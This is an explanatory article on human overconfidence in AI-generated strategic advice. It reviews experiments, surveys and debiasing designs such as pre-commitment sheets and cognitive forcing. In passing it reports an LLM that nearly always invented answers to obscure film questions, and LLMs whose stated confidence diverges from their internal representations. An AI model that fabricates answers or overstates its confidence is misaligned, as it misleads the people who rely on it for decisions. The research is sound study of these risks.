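# Human overconfidence in AI-generated strategic proposals, and how to counteract it in decision support

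## The problem of judging a bold AI proposal

Decision support software informs or recommends a decision that a person still makes. Older systems answer narrow questions, such as whether a loan applicant is likely to default. Large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that are trained on text and answer in prose. They accept much broader questions. A manager can ask one whether to buy a competitor or stop doing business in a country, and get a recommendation with reasons.

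Executives report in surveys that they consult AI in this way, and *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) names negotiation and policymaking as areas where people increasingly hand LLMs decisions under incomplete information. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ commissioned a study of how senior British officials respond to intelligence that AI has helped to produce (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*). Such intelligence can inform a decision on whether to authorise military activity. The officials had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to determine cause and effect. A recommendation to act is largely a claim about what the action will cause, so it depends on the ability the officials trusted less.

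A strategic proposal recommends a course of action that is costly, hard to reverse, rarely repeated and slow to show results. A strategic proposal is bold if experienced people in the field would not have chosen it and may think it mistaken.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and overconfidence

Over-reliance is following wrong AI advice when the person's own judgement or another source would have been better. Under-reliance is rejecting correct AI advice when the person's own judgement is wrong. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to preventable deaths.

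Both terms describe behavior. A manager who distrusts a system but follows it anyway because the board meets tomorrow is still relying on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise treats over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling or attitude. The distinction matters for measurement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers and concluded that people's ratings of their own trust do not show whether they follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

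Most of those experiments have two steps. A participant answers alone, then sees the AI's answer and may change their mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four results that can follow when one of the two is right and the other wrong:

| Participant's first answer | AI advice | What the participant does | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
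| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |

Researchers turn these counts into two rates. Relative self-reliance is how often participants who began with the right answer keep it when given wrong advice. Relative AI reliance is how often participants who began with a wrong answer switch when given correct advice. Someone who accepts all advice scores 0% on relative self-reliance and 100% on relative AI reliance, and someone who rejects all advice gets the reverse, so neither policy shows skill at telling good advice from bad.

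The experimenter has to know which answer was right to fill in the table. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory but mostly impossible in a boardroom. The participants were also lay people or crowd workers, not executives, in 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

Overconfidence is being surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims turn out true. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance and about seventy of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman experienced overconfidence as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that he felt he knew each candidate and could predict how well the candidate would do. Figures from the officer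 school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident about each new candidate.

An AI system's stated confidence can also be inaccurate. Sobotka and colleagues had open-weight LLMs play games in which part of the situation was hidden, and compared what the models stated about the hidden part with what could be read from their internal activity. The internal representations were substantially more accurate than the statements, though they too got worse when an inference took several steps. The result may not hold outside games or for other models, but it is a reason to doubt that a percentage in an LLM's answer reflects what the model represents internally. The recommendation itself can also vary from one run to the next, so a board that asks only once sees just one of the answers the model might give. According to *Choosing LLMs for Strategic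 Agent Interactions* (2026), a single LLM decision is noisy and sensitive to the wording of the prompt. About five repetitions make scores on question-answering tests much more stable, but the paper argues that strategic play needs more, because results there depend on what an opponent does.

### Why strategy is harder to judge than a diagnosis or a piece of code

A programmer who doubts AI-written code can test it within minutes. A doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis can often order another test, and will see many more patients with similar complaints. These checks are imperfect, but both professions discover many of their errors soon enough to learn from them.

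Kahneman studied faulty judgement in experiments and Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts in the field, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had the chance to learn its regularities. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for instance, could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to accuracy.

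In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Strategic decisions*, Kahneman and Klein discussed whether strategy meets the two conditions, using market entry, acquisitions and research spending as examples. Klein said that none of these is really a highly predictable environment, but that there is enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was warier of intuition about unique or nearly unique problems, and said he would be "really concerned about overconfidence" in strategic decisions. An experienced manager's dislike of a bold plan is at least some evidence against it on Klein's view but may be worth very little on Kahneman's, and neither offers a way to decide how much weight to give it.

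A shortage of comparable cases also limits what anyone can learn about the AI adviser. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed some twenty studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas, and found the formulas more accurate in almost every one. This comparison was possible because researchers could count the outcomes, such as academic success or patient relapse. Strategic decisions can rarely be tallied in this way. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, quotes the economist Frank Knight on situations "far too unique" for statistical tables to give any guidance.

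Often there is no agreed correct answer to wait for. Gans builds on a theory by Eric van den Steen in which rational people can hold the same information and still disagree about the best choice, because they started from different beliefs about how the world works. In Gans's model, each decision earns revenue in two ways, by suiting conditions outside the firm and by fitting the firm's other decisions. The choice that best suits outside conditions may fit badly with the other decisions, so whether a firm is right to enter a market can depend on its later decisions about production and staffing. A firm that enters also never sees what would have happened if it had stayed out.

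### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Using DeepMind's data, Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game at 1 in 10,000. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Demis Hassabis (2026), the head of DeepMind, calls it decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. That account may be a little too simple. An Younggil, a professional who reviewed the game, admired the move but also thought that the lead changed hands several times afterwards. Still, AlphaGo won the game, and Move 37 has become the standard example of a machine's choice that looked wrong to experts and was right.

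The same match has counter-examples. In game 4, Lee played a surprising 78th move, and AlphaGo answered badly and lost. NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports Hassabis's explanation that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, when it still estimated its chances of winning at about 70%, and that the estimate collapsed only at move 87. In game 5, AlphaGo made what Hassabis called a bad mistake early on but still won.

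Google gave Lee's move the same 1 in 10,000 chance as Move 37, and it won him the game. Yet *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional who had commentated on the match, later went through the position and was convinced that the move did not work. If he is right, an unsound move succeeded because AlphaGo misplayed its reply. The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how unusual a move is, not whether it is good, and winning the game is also weak evidence that the move was good.

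Go has fixed rules and a clear result within hours, and AlphaGo had played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Its designers could therefore check how often positions it rated at 70% led to a win. An LLM that gives a plan for a new market a 70% chance of success has no comparable record in that market to support the estimate. The people who must decide cannot easily tell whether the proposal is good or a mistake, as the commentators could not at move 37, and unlike the commentators, they will not learn the result within hours.

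### What passing a check is worth

The natural response to a bold proposal is to check it, perhaps by having a team of analysts review the plan. Confidence in a plan that passes should depend on what share of bold proposals are sound to begin with. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the probability that such a plan is sound.

Suppose that 20% of bold proposals are sound. Suppose also that the check passes 90% of the sound ones and, by error, 30% of the unsound ones. Out of 100 proposals, 20 are sound and 18 of those pass. The other 80 are unsound and 24 of those pass. So 42 proposals pass, and 18 of the 42 are sound:

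```
P(sound | pass) = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30)
                = 0.18 / 0.42
                ≈ 43%
```

A proposal that has passed a fairly good check is still more likely to be unsound than sound. This surprises many people because they focus on the 90% and forget the 20%. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect, and Meehl thought it partly explained why his clinicians predicted less accurately than the formulas.

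The check is still worth having. A pass raises the probability that a proposal is sound from 20% to 43%, and a proposal that fails has only about a 3% chance of being sound (2 out of 58). Passing fewer bad proposals would make a pass far more convincing than passing the last few good ones would. A check that passed every sound proposal would raise the 43% only to 45%, whereas one that halved the wrongful passes, from 30% to 15%, would raise it to 60%. Passing a second check with the same error rates would raise it to 69%, if the second check's mistakes were independent of the first's. The same analysts rereading the same documents will probably repeat their mistakes.

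These inputs are invented. A real firm would struggle to estimate its own equivalent of the 20% figure, because it would have to follow up many bold AI proposals and agree on which were sound.

### A market-entry case

In a hypothetical case, a firm asks an AI system where it should grow, and the system recommends a market that the firm's managers had dismissed. Entry would cost 100 million. Success would bring a gross return of 260 million, for a net gain of 160 million, while failure would bring nothing and lose the firm its 100 million. The system estimates a 70% chance of success.

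The expected gain is the probability of success times 260 million, minus the 100 million spent. At 70%, that is 182 − 100 = 82 million, which makes the decision look easy. If the true probability is half that, 35%, the expected result is 91 − 100, a loss of 9 million. The break-even probability is 100/260, or about 38.5%. A firm that could not survive losing 100 million would want a much higher probability than that.

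Cost and return are the same in both calculations, so the only difference is the estimated chance of success, which came from the system whose advice is in question. Even if the firm went ahead and spent 100 million and several years on the venture, it would learn little about whether that estimate was right. Suppose a director thinks 70% and 35% are equally likely to be the true chance of success, and the venture then fails. Failure happens 30% of the time if the first figure is true and 65% of the time if the second is, so the director should raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50% to 68%.

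### The cost of refusing

If a firm turned down every AI proposal its experts disliked, it would reject all 20 sound proposals in every hundred in the Bayes example, along with the 80 bad ones. Officials who reject AI face a similar risk. Hughes and colleagues point out that AI can find patterns in volumes of data that no human analyst could read, and that an intelligence service that declines to use it risks breaching its own standard of comprehensive coverage.

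In the market-entry case, staying out forgoes an expected 82 million if the AI's figure of 70% is right, while entering loses an expected 9 million if the true figure is 35%. A firm that cares only about the average result, and is sure that one of these two figures is true, should therefore enter if it gives the AI's figure at least a one-in-ten chance of being correct. But this threshold depends heavily on the pessimistic figure. If that figure is 20% instead of 35%, entering loses an expected 48 million when it is correct, and the firm would need to give the AI's figure a probability of about 37% before entering.

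## Why decision-makers over-trust AI advice

The market-entry decision depended on an estimate from the AI system itself, which a director could ignore, discount or believe. In three recent experiments, only one of which used executives, participants were free to reject AI advice. In all three, many accepted bad advice and became more sure of themselves.

### Forecasts after consulting ChatGPT

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, Harvard Business Review, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. Each participant looked at a chart of Nvidia's recent share prices and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Half then asked ChatGPT questions and were told not to talk to anyone else, while the other half discussed the stock in small groups without AI. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast.

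In *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), two groups of executives started with similar price expectations. Those who then used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while the peer groups' revised forecasts proved more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the experimenters treated as a sign of overconfidence, while the peer groups became less likely to do so.

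The accuracy result is weaker than it sounds because the experiment covered only one stock, Nvidia, over one month, so nearly 300 revisions were measured against a single share price. Revising a forecast downward made it more accurate, while revising it upward made it less so, which suggests that the price ended below what most participants had expected. If the price had jumped that month, the same conversations with ChatGPT would probably have appeared to improve the executives' forecasts.

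The shifts in the forecasts are better evidence because they do not depend on what the price did later. But the experiment had no group that reconsidered alone, so some of the rise may have come from a second look at a rising chart. Decimals are also an indirect measure of confidence, since an executive who copies a price from ChatGPT may copy the decimals too, without feeling any surer.

The executives' optimism may have come from ChatGPT's answers. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked LLMs to forecast short-term stock returns from past returns and price charts. The models extended recent trends too far, although individual stocks' returns tend to reverse. Their forecasts were too optimistic and their ranges too narrow. Nvidia's share price had risen steeply, and the version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no current market data,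 so the executives may have received an over-optimistic answer and believed it. A chatbot that can look up live prices might have a different effect.

### Following wrong answers

Experimenters can separate the quality of advice from people's readiness to follow it by controlling whether the advice is right. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which covers three studies with 1,372 people and 9,593 individual attempts at a problem (trials). Participants worked through seven problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the correct answer is five cents.

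Most participants had a chat window connected to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. GPT-4o is now an old model, but this matters little because the experimenters chose its answers. Participants were free to ignore the chat and to type any answer.

In the first study, a laboratory study, 238 people had access to the chat and 121 did not. Those with access opened it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they opened it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. The table gives the share of correct answers in this study and in a later one that added money and feedback.

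| Study | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third study, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third study, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80% figure overstates how much the AI changed people's minds, because some of those who followed its wrong advice would have given the same answer anyway. The AI's wrong answer was the one people are already tempted to give, and participants without AI got more than half of the problems wrong.

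The comparison with people who had no AI avoids this difficulty. Accuracy fell by 14.3 percentage points when the AI was wrong, and this average includes problems where participants never opened the chat. If the chat affected only the answers of people who opened it, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). By the same calculation, correct advice raised it by about 46 points (25.2 ÷ 0.544). Correct advice therefore helped more than wrong advice hurt, and the AI's net value depends on how often it is right.

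Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where someone hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking. The studies recorded people's answers but not how they reached them, so someone who carefully checked a wrong explanation and found it convincing would count as having surrendered.

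Participants with the chat were also more confident in their answers, rating their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those without it. Some of the increase was justified, because the AI, which was right about half the time, raised overall accuracy from 45.8% to about 51%. But confidence rose by 11.7 points and accuracy by only about 5.5, so the gap widened from about 20 points to about 26. Confidence fell little when participants happened to get more wrong advice. In the third study, participants rated their confidence after every answer, and these ratings were about as high when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

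#### Deadlines, money and feedback

In the second study, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. The deadline cut accuracy on problems without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. It did not make people open the chat more often, and they followed wrong advice about as often as before (72.3% with the deadline, 74.6% without).

The deadline made it harder to recover from wrong advice. Across the three studies, people who opened the chat and got wrong advice rejected it and found the correct answer 19.7% of the time. Under the deadline, they did so 6.2% of the time, and more of them rejected the advice but still got the problem wrong. Some of these people may have run out of time, since a missing answer counted as an error.

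In the third study, half of the participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Their rate of rejecting wrong advice rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2%, up from 87.6%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

Participants who received money and feedback still followed wrong AI advice more often than they rejected it. They got 45.5% of problems right when the AI was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a problem they worked on without AI. This gap of about 19 points is wider than the 12-point gap among participants who received neither, although the figures without AI are based on one problem per person. The study always combined money with feedback, so it is unclear which of them helped.

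### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A board that receives a proposal can also conclude that it does not know enough to choose. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit this when AI advice is available. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants each faced six difficult questions about films and could decline to answer any of them.

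The experimenters chose the questions because the AI model fails on them. Following good advice is sensible, so an experiment in which people follow good advice reveals no fault in their judgement. The questions asked about small visual details, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, that people rarely write about online. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always invented an answer. Participants with AI declined far fewer questions than those without it:

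| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically, no money | 35% | 1% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

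The extra answers were mostly wrong. With no money at stake, participants without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and those with AI got 9.2%. Some participants must therefore have given up answers they knew or could have guessed, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge.

In Experiment 2, participants rated their confidence after each question. Without AI or money, their average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 and they got 28% right, so on average they were well calibrated. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10%.

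This cost participants money. A correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents and declining neither earned nor lost anything, so answering was worthwhile only for someone more than 50% likely to be right. In experiment 2, participants with AI and money at stake got 17% right, declined 2% and got about 81% wrong. They lost an average of about 38 cents over six questions, compared with about 8 cents for participants without AI.

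Yet the behavior of the participants with AI made sense given how sure they felt. Their confidence averaged 73.5 when money was at stake, and someone with a true 73.5% chance of being right should answer. Their main mistake was being far too sure, rather than being careless about the payoff. A board that makes the same mistake can weigh costs and benefits correctly and still approve a bad plan.

These numbers do not measure how reliable AI advice is. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. A participant who had found chatbots reliable had some reason to expect a correct answer. It remains untested whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the advice were usually right.

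### What executives report

Surveys suggest that many executives trust AI a great deal, though surveys rely on self-reports. Charter, a research and media company that covers work, surveyed 5,002 American office workers in August 2026. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reported that executives were twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI over themselves. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (Prime, 2026), summarising Peck's report, puts the figures at 32.8% of 503 executives, 34.8% of 1,547 managers and 16.3% of 2,952 other employees.

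A random sample of 503 people has a margin of error of about four points, so the survey cannot show whether executives and managers differ. The share is clearly higher in both groups than among other employees. Everyone in the sample already used AI at work and was employed by a firm with at least 100 people, so the share among all executives is probably lower. The survey did not measure whether respondents follow AI advice on important decisions. Trusting AI over one's own judgement might be reasonable for some questions and reckless for others, and the percentages do not distinguish between them.

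ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports a British survey in which 62% of business leaders said they use AI to make most of their decisions, and 46% said they now rely on it more than on colleagues' advice. In the same survey, 70% said they second-guessed their own judgement when AI contradicted them. The research agency 3Gem surveyed 200 owners, founders, chief executives and other leaders, according to Futurism.

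Confluent, the company behind the survey, sells data-streaming software, and some of the results favor its business: 91% of the leaders said they would feel more confident using AI that had real-time data, and 67% planned to invest in data streaming. "Use AI to make a decision" could also mean anything from asking for a summary to following a recommendation. The survey is fair evidence that some British executives rely heavily on AI, but the 62% figure deserves little weight.

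### Which explanations have evidence behind them

Why do people accept bad advice and feel surer afterwards? The researchers offer several explanations, and their experiments test some much better than others.

**Fluent detail.** People may take a detailed, well-written answer as a sign that the system knows the subject. In Çelebi's account of the Nvidia experiment, ChatGPT's detailed and confident answers impressed many executives. Shaw and Nave also think that fluent, confident answers discourage scrutiny, and Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people accept answers because they sound plausible. But none of the three experiments varied the style of the advice, so fluency is only a reasonable guess at what explains their results. A direct test would give the same wrong recommendation to one group in polished prose and to another as a bare figure.

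**Confidence passing from adviser to user.** It is well established that access to AI makes users more confident, since people randomly given access became more confident in both experiments that asked for confidence ratings. The reason is less clear. Users may pick up the AI's confident tone, or they may mistake its apparent knowledge for their own. Marcoccia and colleagues point to earlier research in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. Making the AI sound less certain should help if its tone is the cause, but may help much less if people confuse its knowledge with their own.

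People may over-trust AI advice because accepting it takes less work than checking it. Paying for accuracy partly tests this, because it gives people more reason to make the effort without improving the advice. In experiment 3 of Marcoccia and colleagues, such payments cut requests for AI advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six questions and raised correct answers among people with AI from 11% to 16%. So the unpaid participants could have done somewhat better if they had tried harder. But even when paid, people with AI did much worse than people without it, who got 27% right for the same payments. Either effort is only part of the explanation, or 10 cents is too little to motivate much of it.

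People may defer to AI as they would to an expert. In the first study by Shaw and Nave, participants with higher trust in AI opened the chat more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. This is a correlation, and people who trust AI may differ from others in many ways. ITPro describes research at Lancaster University in which people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Those with a more positive attitude to AI did worse, but only when their guidance came from AI rather than humans. This result fits deference to AI better than it fits general gullibility.

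The Nvidia experiment cannot establish whether deference to AI explains the difference between the groups, because the executives who consulted ChatGPT and those who consulted peers heard different things. Çelebi gives two other possible reasons for the difference, neither of which the experiment tested. ChatGPT does not feel the wariness that a steep price chart can provoke in a person, and people in a group may tone down an extreme forecast so as not to look naive. Both would make peer discussion more cautious without anyone deferring to AI.

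**Pressure to answer fast.** Brian Elliott, a researcher on the Charter survey, thinks executives turn to AI because people expect them to answer many questions at once. Sabah's *Üst düzey yöneticiler yapay zekaya neden kendilerinden daha çok güveniyor?* reports his view that AI lets them appear quick and confident without knowing all the details. In the Confluent survey, 92% of leaders said senior decisions had become faster over the past three years, and 62% said they lacked time to analyse data before a decision was due.

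The deadline study gives this explanation only limited support. Limiting people to thirty seconds per problem did not make them use AI more or follow its wrong answers more often, though it did make them less able to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. But the pressure on an executive differs from a quiz countdown, and it may do most of its harm earlier, when someone decides to ask a chatbot instead of waiting a week for an analyst. None of the experiments tested that choice.

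### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People do not always over-trust machines. Much of the research on advice before chatbots found that people gave it too little weight. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when averaging it with their own would be more accurate.

*Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people became reluctant to use an algorithm after watching it make forecasting errors. They relied on it too little, often preferring a human forecaster even when they had seen the algorithm do better.

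In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported that lay people followed the same numerical advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Only the label changed, so the comparison tests whether people defer to an algorithm's authority. Professionals who made forecasts as part of their work relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

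The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst and his colleagues studied people who had seen the algorithm fail, whereas many people in the appreciation experiments had not. In most of the recent LLM experiments, participants also got no feedback, so they rarely had a clear reason to lose faith in the AI. In Shaw and Nave's third study, participants got feedback on their own answers within seconds and could use it to learn when to be careful. They rejected more wrong advice and also followed correct advice slightly more often, which does not look like a general aversion.

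Executives seldom get feedback that shows whether strategic advice was sound. They may therefore keep trusting a poor AI adviser for a long time, or drop a good one after a single well-known failure. Research on algorithm aversion makes the second reaction plausible, but it did not involve strategic advice.

### From quizzes to strategy

None of the three recent experiments posed a strategic question. The closest was the Nvidia forecast, which asked real executives to predict an uncertain outcome, but a share-price forecast has a clear result after a month and doesn't commit anyone to a course of action. Participants in the other two answered quiz questions for small sums. A board facing a loss of 100 million has far more reason to check the AI's advice, and has staff and weeks to do it. The experiments suggest that larger stakes would reduce over-reliance, but they cannot show by how much.

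The wrong advice in the experiments was also unlike a bold strategic proposal. Shaw and Nave had the AI give the answer that people already found tempting. The film questions covered details that most people had no firm opinion about, and in the Nvidia experiment optimism matched a chart that was already rising. A bold proposal goes against experienced people's own judgement, so they may resist it more than a quiz participant resists a plausible wrong answer, and the professionals in Logg's research did give algorithms less weight. The only evidence here about executives whom AI contradicts is the Confluent survey, in which 70% said that they second-guess themselves, but this doesn't show that they give in to the AI.

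The finding about confidence probably carries over best. It appeared with reasoning problems, where people can work out the answer, and with film questions, where they mostly cannot. The Nvidia experiment also found signs of overconfidence, though its measure was crude. If executives feel about equally sure after good and bad advice, a director's growing confidence while reading an AI proposal is almost no evidence that the proposal is sound.

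Agreement with the proposal may not be much better evidence. Suppose again that 20% of bold proposals are sound, and that an executive accepts sound and unsound ones at the rates at which participants in the first study by Shaw and Nave followed correct and wrong advice, 92.7% and 79.8%:

```
P(sound | accepted) = (0.20 × 0.927) / (0.20 × 0.927 + 0.80 × 0.798)
                    ≈ 22.5%
```

The executive's acceptance raises the probability that the proposal is sound from 20% to 22.5%, whereas the analysts' imperfect check in the earlier example raised it to 43%. With the rates from the study that added money and feedback, 92.2% and 57.7%, acceptance would raise it to about 29%. Quiz rates are a stand-in for what executives would do with strategic proposals, and experienced executives might do better. But the 29% figure depends on immediate feedback on every answer, which no board gets.

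## Forming a judgement before asking the AI

An executive's agreement with an AI proposal is weak evidence that the proposal is good, partly because the executive has already read the proposal when they form that opinion. An opinion written down beforehand cannot have come from the AI. The first step in handling a bold proposal is therefore for everyone involved in the decision to write down their own view before anyone consults the AI.

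### The pre-commitment sheet

Each person works alone and fills in one page with the objective, the constraints, a preferred option, a probability of success and what would change their mind. In the market-entry case, a director's sheet might look like this (the details are invented):

| Line | Director's entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Raise profit within six years without endangering the existing business |
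| Constraints | Spend at most 100 million; still meet the loan terms if all of it is lost; keep the experienced managers at home |
| Preferred option | Expand where we already sell and stay out of the new market |
| Probability of success | 30% that entering the new market would return 260 million within six years |
| What would change my mind | A signed agreement with a national distributor, or proof that most recent foreign entrants made a profit |

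"Success" needs a definition that someone can check later. Otherwise, two directors who both write 30% may be estimating different things. The last line should name something observable, because "better evidence" is too vague to hold anyone to.

One person, perhaps the company secretary, collects the sheets. An analyst with no part in the decision then puts the question to the AI and tells the directors only which option it recommends. If no sheet covers that option, each director fills in a second sheet for it. The directors read the AI's reasons and estimate only after this step. Each then writes a revised probability next to the first, with the reason for the change.

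In this case the director's 30% is below the break-even probability of 38.5%, and the AI's estimate is 70%. If the director takes a weighted average and gives the AI's figure a weight of *w*, entry becomes attractive at a fairly low weight:

```
30% + w × (70% − 30%) > 38.5%   when   w > 0.21
```

People usually move about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. A shift of that size would take the director to 43% and change the decision from no to yes. With both estimates written down, the director can ask whether the AI's deserves more than a fifth of the weight. A director who saw the AI's 70% first might settle on 45% without noticing that the AI had influenced the figure.

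### Anchoring in a war game

Anchoring is the influence of the first answer a person sees on their later judgement. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a case from the US Army War College, which trains senior officers. On 18 July 2025, officers on a staff course played a game about operations in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged the team from starting with AI because of lessons from earlier experiments.

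As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. Donovan's plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this only thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the plan anchored the team, delayed necessary changes and nearly made it lose the game.

They call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and it is thin because they describe one team and don't compare it with a team that planned without AI, which might also have overlooked the resource limits. The player's remark is a better example of deference than of anchoring, since the team had already found the flaw. With a written list of constraints, the players could have checked the plan straight away, but someone might still have trusted the AI over the list.

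In an exercise on 1 July, student Army strategists worked out how the United States should respond to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students did move away from the AI's first recommendation, and their final proposal was far less aggressive. But neither they nor the AI brought up Taiwan, which the lead facilitator considered an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf blame the AI's inability to reason about situations without precedent. A simpler explanation is that neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan. If the students had written sheets before consulting the AI, they would probably have left Taiwan out of those too, because it seems not to have occurred to them.

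Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before "running it by" an AI. This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it has to come from controlled experiments.

### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they can see or accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis serves this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online participants.

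Participants saw a photograph of a meal. They had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and pick a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others got one of three forcing designs, which made them answer before seeing the suggestion (they could then revise their answer), wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

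The table shows the results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but participants who worked without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore supports making people pause, but it doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

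Overall accuracy barely changed, from 56% to 57%, which suggests that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so accuracy on the rest must have fallen from about 72% to about 67%. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time (5 ÷ 24). This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, but it supports forcing for bold proposals if most of them are unsound, as the earlier Bayes example assumed.

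Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, though the average differences were small. Participants rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without. That difference was not significant, but they did find the forcing designs more complex. The results showed more clearly that participants who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. A firm should therefore be wary of choosing between designs by asking users which they prefer.

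People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, gained more from forcing on one measure. When the AI was wrong, they got both choices right 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2% without it, while other participants rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the first choice alone, the two groups gained similar amounts (21 and 17 points), so forcing also helped people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

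Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric assessments of violence risk. They failed particularly among participants with a low need for cognition.

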